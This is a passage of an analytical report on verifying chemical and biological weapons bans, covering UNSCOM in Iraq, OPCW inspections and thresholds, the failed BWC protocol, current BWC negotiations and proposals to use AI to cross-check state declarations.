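| Lost, stolen or wasted | 923 | The largest item, an alleged theft, was probably untrue |
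| Left over in 1991 | 18,023 | Apparently based on a count made in 1995 |

The three lower entries add up to the first to within a kilogram. UNSCOM thought that Iraq had worked backwards, choosing at least one of the figures to make the balance come out at zero. Iraq had few production records, so it estimated how much agent it had made, then calculated how much media that would have required. For its own estimate, UNSCOM took the imports it knew of and subtracted what Iraq said it had used or lost and what inspectors had seen destroyed. It rejected the alleged theft. At least 2,160 kilograms remained unexplained, less than 7 per cent of the known imports but enough to make agents in quantities comparable with those Iraq had declared. The inspectors could not say whether Iraq had used this media, kept it or thrown it away.

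In August 1998, Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had forbidden weapons or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused, saying that Iraq controlled the information needed to settle the matter. The resolutions could fairly be read as requiring Iraq to provide the explanation, but that requirement could not establish what had happened to the growth media. Inspections ended that December. UNSCOM reported the following month that it had no confidence that Iraq had destroyed all its agents or that no biological weapons remained.

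In September 2002, the American and British governments cited the missing growth media in their public cases against Iraq. The CIA went further in *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), asserting that Iraq had "invested more heavily in biological weapons" since the inspectors left. UNMOVIC resumed inspections on 27 November, less than four months before the United States and its allies invaded, and drew up a list of unresolved questions based initially on UNSCOM's 1999 report.

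The discrepancy in the growth media was strong evidence in 1995, when the question was whether Iraq had run a weapons programme, but weak evidence in 2002, when the question was whether it had kept any weapons. Suppose an analyst in 1995 thought Iraq was as likely as not to have run a programme, and that a country with a programme had a 90 per cent chance of showing imports like these, compared with 1 per cent for a country without one. Learning of the imports would raise the probability of a programme from 50 to about 99 per cent. In 2002, Iraq had either kept some weapons or destroyed them all in secret without keeping records. Either would probably have left a gap in its accounts. If the chance of a gap was 95 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second, finding one would raise the probability of surviving weapons from 50 to only 51 per cent. Iraq's long record of lying was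 a reason to start above 50 per cent, but the gap would still have added almost nothing.

The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of biological weapons, but it heard a possible explanation for some of the missing media. A former worker in the programme told the group that, between 1989 and early 1991, Iraq had used about 550 kilograms of the media it declared "lost" to produce anthrax that it never declared. This is one person's testimony, but it concerns the same kind of media that Iraq had said was stolen, a claim UNSCOM did not believe. If the worker was right, the inspectors had correctly identified a false entry, and the media had been used up more than a decade before governments cited the gap in 2002.

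## The Chemical Weapons Convention: routine inspection of a civilian industry

The 193 states in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997, accept inspectors by choice, whereas Iraq accepted them because it had lost a war. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections, mostly at ordinary factories that nobody suspects of violations. Chemical plants can make medicines, pesticides or the ingredients of nerve agents, often with similar equipment, so the CWC is the closest working model for verifying limits on other dual-use fields.

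### A ban defined by purpose

Like the BWC, the CWC uses a general purpose criterion. It permits toxic chemicals and their ingredients for purposes such as industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. The type and quantity must also fit the purpose, which gives inspectors something to measure. A laboratory could justify holding five grams of the nerve agent sarin to test an antidote, but not five tonnes.

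A recent case shows why the negotiators did not rely on a list. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists have also made since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers. Epibatidine is not on the treaty's lists. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, replied in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its origin.

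Under the same rule, member states may hold tear gas for riot control, and most do, but they may not use it as a method of warfare. Laboratories working for the OPCW have found the tear gas CS in battlefield samples from Ukraine. Chemical analysis can identify the substance, but investigators need other evidence to establish who used it and why.

### Three schedules and their thresholds

The treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, because a rule about purpose does not identify which factories to inspect. UK government guidance (2016) describes the schedules as roughly based on commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with a history as weapons and little other use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A state may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol,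 which ink makers use and which can be converted into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics.

A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because their operators could switch them to making other chemicals. The rules are stricter for compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in chemical weapons.

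| Category | A state must declare a site above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nearly any production; laboratories making under 100 grams are exempt | Every declared site | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 229 | 42 |
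| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of a compound with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

The Schedule 3 thresholds apply to a whole site. A declaration form in the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) gives the example of three plants on one site that expect to make 10, 5 and 6 tonnes of the same chemical. The total of 21 tonnes is below the 30-tonne declaration threshold, so the owner has nothing to declare. Only chemicals that pass 30 tonnes count towards the 200-tonne inspection threshold. A site making 180 tonnes of phosgene and 25 tonnes of hydrogen cyanide would therefore declare the phosgene but stay below the inspection threshold. If it made ten more tonnes of hydrogen cyanide, it would be open to inspection.

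### From the declaration to the factory

Each year, governments collect figures from their companies and send the OPCW two declarations, one on the past year and one on the year ahead. The site and inspection counts in the table come from the organisation's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025), which also records that only 76 of the 102 states that declared past activities did so on time.

The OPCW selects Schedule 2 sites for inspection according to the risk each one poses. It selects Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites largely at random, with weights that spread inspections across countries. A site that has already been inspected under another category is less likely to be selected again. At the 2024 rate, a Schedule 2 site could expect an inspection about every five years. A plant in the largest category would wait 32 years on average and have about a 27 per cent chance of an inspection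 in any ten-year period.

Schedule 2 sites get at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, and Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites get at least five days. Inspectors compare the site with its declaration, look at equipment and records, and check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. The American Chemical Society calls these visits "cooperative events". Factory managers have little reason to fear them, but five days' notice gives a site enough time to clean a reactor before inspectors arrive.

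Inspectors rarely take samples. They did so in six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, and in none in 2021 or 2022. When they take samples, they can set the analysing instrument to report only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, which keeps the company's other compounds secret. This comes close to the ideal case in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which monitoring reveals only whether a state is complying. But an instrument in this mode will miss a weapon that is not in the library.

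### How managed access works

Managed access matters most in a challenge inspection, which can take inspectors into a military base or a secret laboratory. Under the rules for these inspections in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. But a host that holds something back must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

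One method is random selective access, in which the host limits how many rooms or buildings the inspectors enter and the inspectors choose which. Suppose a base has 50 identical bunkers, five of which hold chemical shells, and the host agrees to open ten. If the inspectors pick the ten at random, they have a 69 per cent chance of opening at least one of the five, compared with no chance if the host picks, and the host still keeps 40 bunkers closed.

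The treaty also addresses the dispute over site boundaries that hampered the visits to Russia, where officials defined a site by its legal owner. The state that demands a challenge inspection draws a perimeter on a map, and this perimeter may not cut through buildings or existing security fences. The host can propose a different perimeter, but it cannot exclude a building merely because another organisation owns it.

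### The record since 1997

Eight states declared chemical weapons, one of which still insists that the OPCW not name it. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of all 70,494 tonnes in the most dangerous category. They had also confirmed that the owners of 97 former weapons plants had destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23 to peaceful use. This was a considerable achievement, but it was the easier part of verification, because the owners had declared what they had and inspectors could watch them destroy it.

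The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 during the pandemic and recovered to 200 in both 2024 and 2025. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but Arias warned in March 2026 that rising costs and poor security might keep it from completing the 2026 programme. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that a quarter of the €83 million annual budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Sabrina Dallafior, who succeeded Arias, told staff that operations would pause in December.

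In 2024, inspectors found issues that needed further attention at 11 industry sites, and after 108 visits they asked for more information in the declarations. None of this was evidence of a weapons programme. Most of the industry is probably innocent, but inspectors who give days of notice and take few samples would also miss a careful cheat, so the clean results are only modest evidence of compliance.

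The trade figures are less reassuring. When one member state exports a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical to another, both should report the shipment. For 2023, 807 transfers were large enough to require a report, and the two states' declarations disagreed on 567 of them, or 70 per cent. Many of these mismatches could be innocent, caused by different customs codes or by shipments that left in one year and arrived in the next. But with so many innocent mismatches, a diverted shipment would be hard to notice. Iraq's purchases of growth media exposed its biological weapons programme because hardly anyone else bought them by the tonne, whereas member states reported trading about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023.

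### Novichok agents

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok family of nerve agents late in the Cold War. Russia declared the world's largest chemical weapons stockpile, but no Novichok, and destroyed the declared stockpile under inspection by 2017. In March 2018, somebody used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. The same nerve agent later killed a woman in nearby Amesbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility and was still sending the OPCW notes about the case in February 2026.

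Making a Novichok agent as a weapon was always illegal under the general purpose criterion. But these agents were not on the schedules, so routine inspections were not designed to look for them. Member states agreed in 2019 to add them, and the change took effect in June 2020. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), this was the first amendment to the schedules since the treaty began.

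Listing the agents earlier might not have revealed the source, because an assassin needs only a small amount. NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, reproduces the treaty's definition of a chemical weapons production facility, which excludes any plant with a capacity of less than a tonne. The treaty's thresholds suit weapons meant for armies, and a laboratory making a few grams can fall below them even when the chemical is listed.

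### The gaps in Syria's declaration

Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which other countries helped to destroy. OPCW specialists then compared its declaration with documents, samples and interviews. The government of Bashar al-Assad amended the declaration 20 times under questioning, adding a production plant, four research facilities, six chemical agents and many munitions. The specialists raised 26 formal issues, and only seven had been resolved when Assad fell in December 2024.

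Wide access did not always resolve inspectors' questions. The OPCW's 41-member executive council had ordered twice-yearly inspections at Barzah, a military research centre, with "full and unfettered access to all buildings". In November 2018, the inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical there. At another round of inspections six years later, they still had no explanation that would let them close the matter.

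The new Syrian government has cooperated, handing over more than 50,000 pages of records. The records and other findings support the OPCW's earlier conclusion that the Assad government had hidden part of its programme. More than 100 places may have been involved, and inspectors had visited 20 of them by March 2026. Despite the government's cooperation, some evidence was lost. In January, a team went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders but learned that someone had removed them a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs.

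The routine system had little chance of finding these weapons, because it begins with what a state chooses to declare. The treaty addresses undeclared sites through challenge inspections.

### The inspection that no state has requested

Any member state can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The executive council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands and has no right to refuse. It can negotiate the perimeter, though, and has up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let the inspectors inside. They may watch the exits in the meantime.

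The OPCW trains for challenge inspections every year, yet no state has ever requested one. Supporters can read this as a sign of success. The treaty's negotiators expected routine inspections to make declared factories too risky for a weapons programme, and challenge inspections to do the same for hidden sites. A government that knows inspectors could arrive anywhere may decide not to cheat, leaving other states no reason to request an inspection. This is plausible but almost impossible to test, since a deterred state looks the same as one that never wanted the weapons.

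The other reading is that states consider a challenge inspection too risky to request. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence to explain its choice of site, and may face a retaliatory demand to inspect its own. The inspectors may also find nothing. Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure that a site is illicit, and that inspectors would find proof at an illicit site half the time, given the delay. There would then be a 65 per cent chance of finding nothing. That result should reduce the government's confidence only to 54 per cent, but the accused state would present it as proof of innocence. Each year without a request also makes the first one look more like a hostile act.

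Two cases favour this second reading. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaching it but never requested a challenge inspection. In Syria, the threat of one did not stop Assad's government from hiding chemical agents or using them. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one instead of launching air strikes in April 2018. Syria is an imperfect test because the OPCW already had special missions there, which gave other states less reason to request a challenge inspection. Still, the lack of requests in these cases gives a state that cheats some reason to discount the threat.

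The OPCW's own staff cannot step in unless a member state asks. Arias told member states in March 2026 that allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war were "of serious concern", but that he had no authority to act on his own initiative and had received no sufficiently substantiated request.

### Why the thresholds do not transfer

An army needs chemical weapons by the tonne, because wind dilutes the agent and no chemical multiplies after its release. Making that much requires large plants and many deliveries of ingredients. The treaty can therefore exempt thousands of small users and still cover most of the sites that matter to a military programme.

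Because living organisms reproduce, a laboratory with a small stock could soon have a large one. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it and its descendants divided every half-hour, with unlimited food and space, they would weigh a kilogram in about 25 hours. Real cultures grow more slowly, but inspectors who confirmed that a laboratory was within a stock limit would still know little about how much it could produce by the following week.

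Negotiators could instead set thresholds for the means of growing microbes, such as fermenter volume or purchases of growth media. This might catch a programme like Iraq's, which needed agent in bulk. It would not work for a pathogen that spreads between people, because the pathogen would multiply in the people it infected. Gain-of-function experiments on such pathogens also need only tiny amounts.

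A quantity threshold means even less for freely copied software, since one copy of an intrusion tool is as useful as a thousand. Training a large AI model uses a measurable amount of compute, but that amount does not limit how many people can later run the model.

### What could carry over

Legally, the purpose-based ban would be the easiest part of the CWC to transfer. The BWC already has one, and a ban on intrusion software would almost certainly need one, because a list of banned items could quickly fall out of date. The CWC's members took 22 years to amend their list of chemicals. But a purpose-based ban would be harder to enforce in these fields than it is for chemicals. Nobody could credibly claim that five tonnes of sarin were for medical research, whereas a freezer of enhanced virus or a file of exploits may be consistent with both defence and attack.

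Managed access could also work in biological laboratories, where inspectors might use a genetic test that shows only whether a sample contains an agreed pathogen. This would keep a company's other strains confidential but, like the chemical library, would miss anything that nobody had listed. With software, the host would need to let inspectors test a program without copying it or reading all its code. A host can cover a machine with a sheet and leave the rest of the room open to view, but a program has no such obvious division between what inspectors need to see and what the owner needs to hide.

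The most useful part of the model may be its standing technical body, the OPCW, which keeps trained inspectors and regularly tests the laboratories it relies on. At the end of 2024 it had approved 30 laboratories in 25 countries to analyse environmental samples. When it investigated a suspected attack in Ukraine that year, two of them independently examined the same samples, so the result did not depend on one government's claims. Such a body can also preserve records and skills through long periods of obstruction, as the OPCW did with Syria.

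Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby (CBW Magazine, 2025) argue that an effective BWC would need declarations, visits and inspections similar to those of the CWC, though they see little prospect of this soon. Negotiators tried to add such measures in the 1990s, with a draft protocol modelled partly on the CWC.

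## The Biological Weapons Convention: attempts to add verification

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has 189 parties and no inspectors. Its permanent staff, the four-person Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, collects reports and prepares meetings. Figures in Richard Guthrie's daily reports from the treaty's meetings (Guthrie, 2025) imply an annual budget of about $2 million. The budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is more than forty times as large. Governments have been trying to add a means of checking compliance since 1991, and in 2001 they had a nearly complete text.

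### What Article I forbids

Under Article I, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same ban covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such microbes or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

Article I of the convention bans biological agents according to their purpose and contains no list of pathogens. A laboratory may lawfully keep a flask of anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. The negotiators of 1972 chose this general purpose criterion because many dangerous agents also have legitimate uses, and it remains useful. Guthrie (2026) points out in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* that the ban extends even to pathogens that nobody has yet discovered. It therefore also covers a virus that somebody designs with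 AI. But the criterion makes verification harder, because inspectors who identify an agent still have to find out what it is for.

Article I bans development but does not mention research, and governments have never agreed on where research ends and development begins. It also does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited.

### Complaints without inspectors

A state that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Neither route has settled a serious dispute.

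In 1997, Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects on its fields from an aircraft. The parties met, a dozen governments sent in comments, and the British chairman reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion. In 2022, Russia requested consultations over its allegation that the United States was supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The consultations ended without agreement. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, but only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Many governments thought the accusation baseless, but the BWC had no neutral inspectors to investigate it and report their findings.

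### The expert study of 1992–1993

The parties, who hold a review conference about every five years, first took up verification seriously at the 1991 conference. They asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible measures from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The experts identified 21 measures, 12 that could be carried out off-site and nine that required access to the site.

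| Group | Measures | What they may leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring information | Publications; laws; data on transfers and production; sharing between states | Secret work produces few publications |
| Exchanging data | Declarations; notifications | A state can leave a site out |
| Remote sensing | Satellites; aircraft; sensors on the ground | A weapons laboratory can occupy an ordinary building |
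| Inspecting from outside the site | Sampling; observation; auditing | Traces near a plant may come from lawful work or from nature |
| Exchange visits | Visits under international arrangements | The host decides what visitors see |
| Inspecting on site | Interviews; visual inspection; checks on key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examinations | Staff, strains and equipment may all have a lawful explanation |
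| Continuous monitoring | Instruments; resident personnel | Present work says little about past purpose |

The experts considered how much information each measure would yield, whether it could distinguish permitted from prohibited activity, what it would cost and how much it would endanger commercial secrets. They concluded that no single measure was sufficient but that some would work better in combination. For example, auditors might find that a plant had bought far more growth media than its vaccine output required, and interviewers might then find out whether its staff could explain the difference.

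The group reported in September 1993 that some of the measures would strengthen the treaty. Guthrie notes that no intergovernmental body has examined the science of BWC verification as thoroughly since, although the report came out two years before anyone had sequenced a bacterium's whole genome.

### The draft protocol

A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to turn these ideas into a legally binding protocol, an additional treaty that BWC members could join. The group began substantive work in 1995. In March 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text of about 200 pages. It proposed three layers of verification and an international organisation, like the one the CWC had set up.

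The first was a set of mandatory declarations. States would have reported past weapons programmes, current biodefence work (research on protection against germ attack), highest-containment laboratories, vaccine plants, some other production sites and certain work with listed pathogens. The list would only have determined what states had to declare, without changing the general ban in Article I.

As the next measure, the organisation's staff would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, with about two weeks' notice, mainly to encourage accurate declarations. Other visits would have helped a state prepare its declaration or clear up a question about it. The host could have limited what visitors saw, and random visits would not have covered undeclared sites.

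Investigations would have dealt with suspected breaches. A field investigation would have examined an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease, such as the one at Sverdlovsk. A facility investigation would have taken inspectors to a particular site, whether or not it had been declared. A facility investigation would have needed the approval of a majority of the executive council, whereas a challenge inspection under the CWC goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. This would have made the protocol's strongest tool harder to use than the CWC's challenge inspections, which no state has ever used.

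### The American rejection and the replies

On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support the text and that redrafting could not fix it. He argued that the methods that had worked for other weapons did not suit biology. He said the protocol would do little to raise confidence that states were complying or to deter those that were not, and would put American biodefence work and business secrets at risk.

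Mahley had a strong case that the protocol would not provide confidence in compliance. If a government declared 40 legitimate laboratories and hid a weapons laboratory in a forty-first building, no number of random visits to the 40 would find it. The protocol's supporters replied that they aimed to make cheating harder, not to prove compliance. A cheating government would have to either lie in a formal declaration or keep its weapons programme out of its best-staffed and best-equipped laboratories. Intelligence services could also have compared declarations with their own information, and would have had a formal channel for raising suspicions. These measures would have made cheating harder, though nobody could say by how much.

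Concern about business secrets had grown since the Russian visits to Pfizer in 1994. Supporters answered that hosts would control access, that several governments had held practice visits without losing secrets, and that American chemical plants had been receiving CWC inspectors since 2000. This was a good answer for visits to declared sites but a weaker one for facility investigations, where a host that used its right to conceal sensitive items might look guilty.

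The two American objections also conflicted, as Coe and Vaynman's trade-off implies, because stronger inspections would have increased confidence in compliance but exposed more secrets. Critics complained that American officials had spent years pressing for narrower declarations and less intrusive visits, then rejected the protocol as too weak. The criticism was fair, but any protocol strong enough to detect cheating might still have been too intrusive for the United States to accept.

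Six weeks after the rejection, The New York Times revealed some of the secret US biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it would spread an agent. In Nevada, a Pentagon agency had built a small production plant from commercially available equipment to find out whether terrorists could do so unnoticed, and had run it with harmless bacteria. Officials said the work was defensive and lawful. Some arms control lawyers disagreed about the bomblet, because Article I includes an exception for protective purposes in its part on agents but not in its part on weapons. An inspector visiting either project would have seen much the same things as in a small weapons programme. The projects strengthened the case for declaring biodefence work, since the United States had left them out of its annual reports to other parties. They also showed why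 a government with honest reasons for such work might fear having to explain it.

The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the American refusal was enough to stop it. According to *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (Guthrie, 2025), some delegates wanted to carry on without the United States, and a different voting rule would have let them. They might still have failed. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who took part in the last stages and chairs the current talks, recalled that governments remained far apart on many fundamental issues. One was export controls. Article X gives parties a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and some developing countries wanted fewer trade restrictions in return for accepting inspections. Countries that export biotechnology wanted to keep the right to refuse a sale.

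The group's mandate still exists on paper, but it has not met since 2001.

### Confidence-building measures

The parties still have an annual exchange of information, which they agreed on in 1986 and expanded in 1991. Each state fills in forms about its high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons work and vaccine plants. It may publish the completed forms or share them only with other governments.

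Participation has improved. Guthrie counts 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024, the latter equal to about 60 per cent of the present membership. A missing return is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Bhutan's delegate said in 2025 that the main obstacle was a lack of resources, and other small states agreed. A health ministry with few staff may have nobody to trace every relevant laboratory. Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach, in which a state starts with the forms it already has the information to complete.

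A complete return is not strong evidence of compliance either. The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987, when Biopreparat was in full operation. Nobody is assigned to check the forms, and delegates broadly agree that they contain too little information to judge compliance. The forms still have more modest uses. Preparing a return makes a government find out what its own laboratories are doing, and other governments may ask about changes from one year to the next.

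Fewer states might complete the forms if they were more demanding, but simplifying them could make the answers less useful. States also disagree about what to add. Russia wants states to report military medical work they carry out in other countries, a proposal that fits its accusations about American-funded laboratories. Several delegations have suggested making submission mandatory, which would probably increase the number of returns but would not provide a way to check what governments report.

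### Current proposals

Some advocates of verification would divide the 2001 package into parts. Under this modular protocol, states might agree first on how to investigate a suspicious outbreak and later on declarations or visits, and each state would join the parts it was ready for. A dispute over one part would not block the rest. However, a government with something to hide could join only the parts that did not threaten it. Developing countries might also object to separating inspections from help with technology, since the link between them is their main source of leverage.

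States can be more transparent without a new treaty. In a peer review, which France first tried in 2013, a government invites foreign experts to examine how it applies the BWC. Other states have opened individual laboratories to visitors. The host chooses the site and the date, so such visits cannot expose a hidden programme, and some governments regard them as a distraction from real verification. The visits can still show which kinds of access let visitors answer their questions and which secrets a laboratory has trouble protecting.

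A scientific advisory mechanism would review developments that affect the treaty. In the version under negotiation, a committee of up to 25 experts would report to a larger group open to all parties, and temporary groups would study particular subjects. The experts could, for instance, tell governments whether a new sequencing method makes some form of inspection practical, without having to judge whether anyone has cheated. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes the discussions UNIDIR has been holding on how this advice might work. The scientific mechanism has become politically tied to another for international cooperation, and neither is likely to pass without the other.

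The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which Meyer circulated in October 2025, proposed that talks continue in a new group on compliance and verification, open to all parties. The group would study on-site and off-site inspections, mandatory declarations, rapid investigations of alleged breaches and a possible permanent organisation. In the meantime, the draft encouraged states to try out measures with their own industries. VEREX and the Ad Hoc Group covered much the same topics, although the new group could take account of 30 years of change in biology.

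Under that draft, the new group would report, again by consensus, to the review conference expected in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference earlier. The parties would then still have to negotiate and ratify any treaty. Even if every stage went well, a government that began secret work today would be unlikely to face mandatory BWC inspections before the mid-2030s.

### The Working Group of 2022–2026

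These proposals come from the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, which the 2022 review conference created. It too works by consensus. The conference gave it 60 working days over four years to address verification and six other subjects, and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025.

Guthrie identifies Russia and Iran as the two countries that have blocked agreement in recent years. In December 2024, the group was considering a special conference to adopt the scientific and cooperation mechanisms early, until Russia objected over the mandate, a concern hardly any other government shared. In December 2025, the group closed its seventh session without a report. Delegates had agreed on about half of the draft and had reached only page 21 of 29.

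The annual meeting of all parties, held the following week, was supposed to build on the result but lasted one day. The meeting's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that 119 delegations adopted an agenda but could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. Russia had objected for several years to how observers take part.

The talks moved faster in 2026. In February, delegates clearly agreed that the new verification group should exist, but they disagreed about what it should verify. The United States wanted to confine it to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many other states wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the promise to share technology in Article X. Delegates also argued over whether every measure must be legally binding. Some said that no voluntary system had ever been effective,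 while others thought that voluntary steps could supplement a binding core.

At the August session, delegates at first declined to confirm passages that they had already accepted in informal talks. Meyer then divided them into small groups, which made more progress. Guthrie (2026), in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, reports that by the end delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, including nearly all the topics that the verification group would cover. The outcome was less secure than this figure suggests, because agreement on each part was provisional until the whole report passed, and the remaining passages included some of the oldest disputes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out controls on transfers of materials and technology as deeply contested. Delegates had also not settled the role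 of consensus in future bodies, which would determine whether one government could block those bodies as well. Meyer said that the last steps were the problem, comparing the task to climbing the Himalaya, according to the United Nations transcript of the last meeting.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned the same meeting that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates had begun to discuss privately using a different forum, and Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 the obvious choice. Because that treaty bans the use of biological weapons, it could serve as the basis for investigating alleged attacks, the part of verification that Littlewood would put first. It has no provision on sharing technology for states to argue about, but it also offers no obvious basis for inspecting a laboratory before an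 attack.

The final session opened on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. In a video message to the delegates, UN secretary-general António Guterres listed what the treaty still lacked, including a permanent scientific body and any way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). If the group adopts a report, the review conference due in 2027 will decide whether to set up the new bodies, unless governments request an earlier special conference to do so. If it does not, the review conference will have to decide whether to spend another four years on the subject.

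### President Trump's "AI verification system"

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the idea to risky pathogen research, which he blamed for the COVID-19 pandemic. The announcement surprised specialists because the United States had resisted binding verification since 2001. Russia called the proposal "brilliant".

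Neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. The explanation came at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments complete and improve their annual returns, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and trace outbreaks, and screen orders for synthetic DNA to keep dangerous sequences from the wrong customers. He said that AI might eventually support verification measures too, but he did not explain how, and his closing call for new thinking on verification did not mention AI.

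Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings, attended and objects in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* that the speakers gave an introductory survey of AI and barely discussed verification. When an audience member asked how anyone would establish that such a system worked and keep states' confidence in it, they avoided the question. Zanders also notes that the United States had submitted no paper on the idea to the Working Group, which met the week before and was the natural place for one. He infers from this, and from the improvised passages around the pledge in the speech, that the president had no concrete system in mind.

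Lucas Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, had argued for using the pledge anyway in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025). Fluegel accepted that AI would not solve verification but advised diplomats to treat the remark as a political signal. High-level American attention to the BWC is rare, and Fluegel warned that the opportunity would pass if nobody acted quickly. Fluegel thought a president who wanted to export American technology might pay for AI tools that helped poorer countries with disease research and annual returns. These aims are sensible, and DiNanno's list overlapped with them, but they would strengthen the treaty without verifying compliance.

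The American position on verification seems to have narrowed in 2026. Guthrie's daily reports on the February and August sessions record no American proposal for an AI system, but they do record the United States seeking a narrower scope for the verification group and, in August, raising questions about the words "legally-binding". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that the administration, fearing that AI could help attackers, was reviving domestic biosecurity work it had earlier cut. That work may improve American defences, but it doesn't give other countries a way to check what anyone is doing.

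### What AI could compare, and why it cannot read intent

Part of the technical idea behind the pledge is sound. Much of the useful evidence about laboratories is already public, but it is scattered across millions of documents in dozens of languages.

Suppose a government's annual return lists one laboratory that works on plague. Software could search scientific papers, patents and job advertisements for other people in the country who study plague, and find a second institute missing from the return. With customs records, it could also compare the institute's purchases with those of similar institutes elsewhere. An analyst could do this for one country, but hardly for 189 countries every year. The omission might be an oversight that a polite question could settle, but the inspectors in Iraq made their breakthrough with a comparison of this kind.

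Genetic data could help investigators trace the cause of an outbreak. In 1998, American scientists reported finding DNA from several strains of anthrax in tissue from the Sverdlovsk victims, which a single batch of infected meat would not easily explain. AI could speed up such comparisons and look for signs that somebody had altered a genome. But laboratories can make some changes that look natural, and proof that a strain is engineered would not show whether its makers wanted a vaccine or a weapon.

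These verification methods depend on access to data. Governments would have to agree to share customs files and unpublished sequences, which firms and armed forces have reasons to keep private. A secret programme would also try to leave no public trace.

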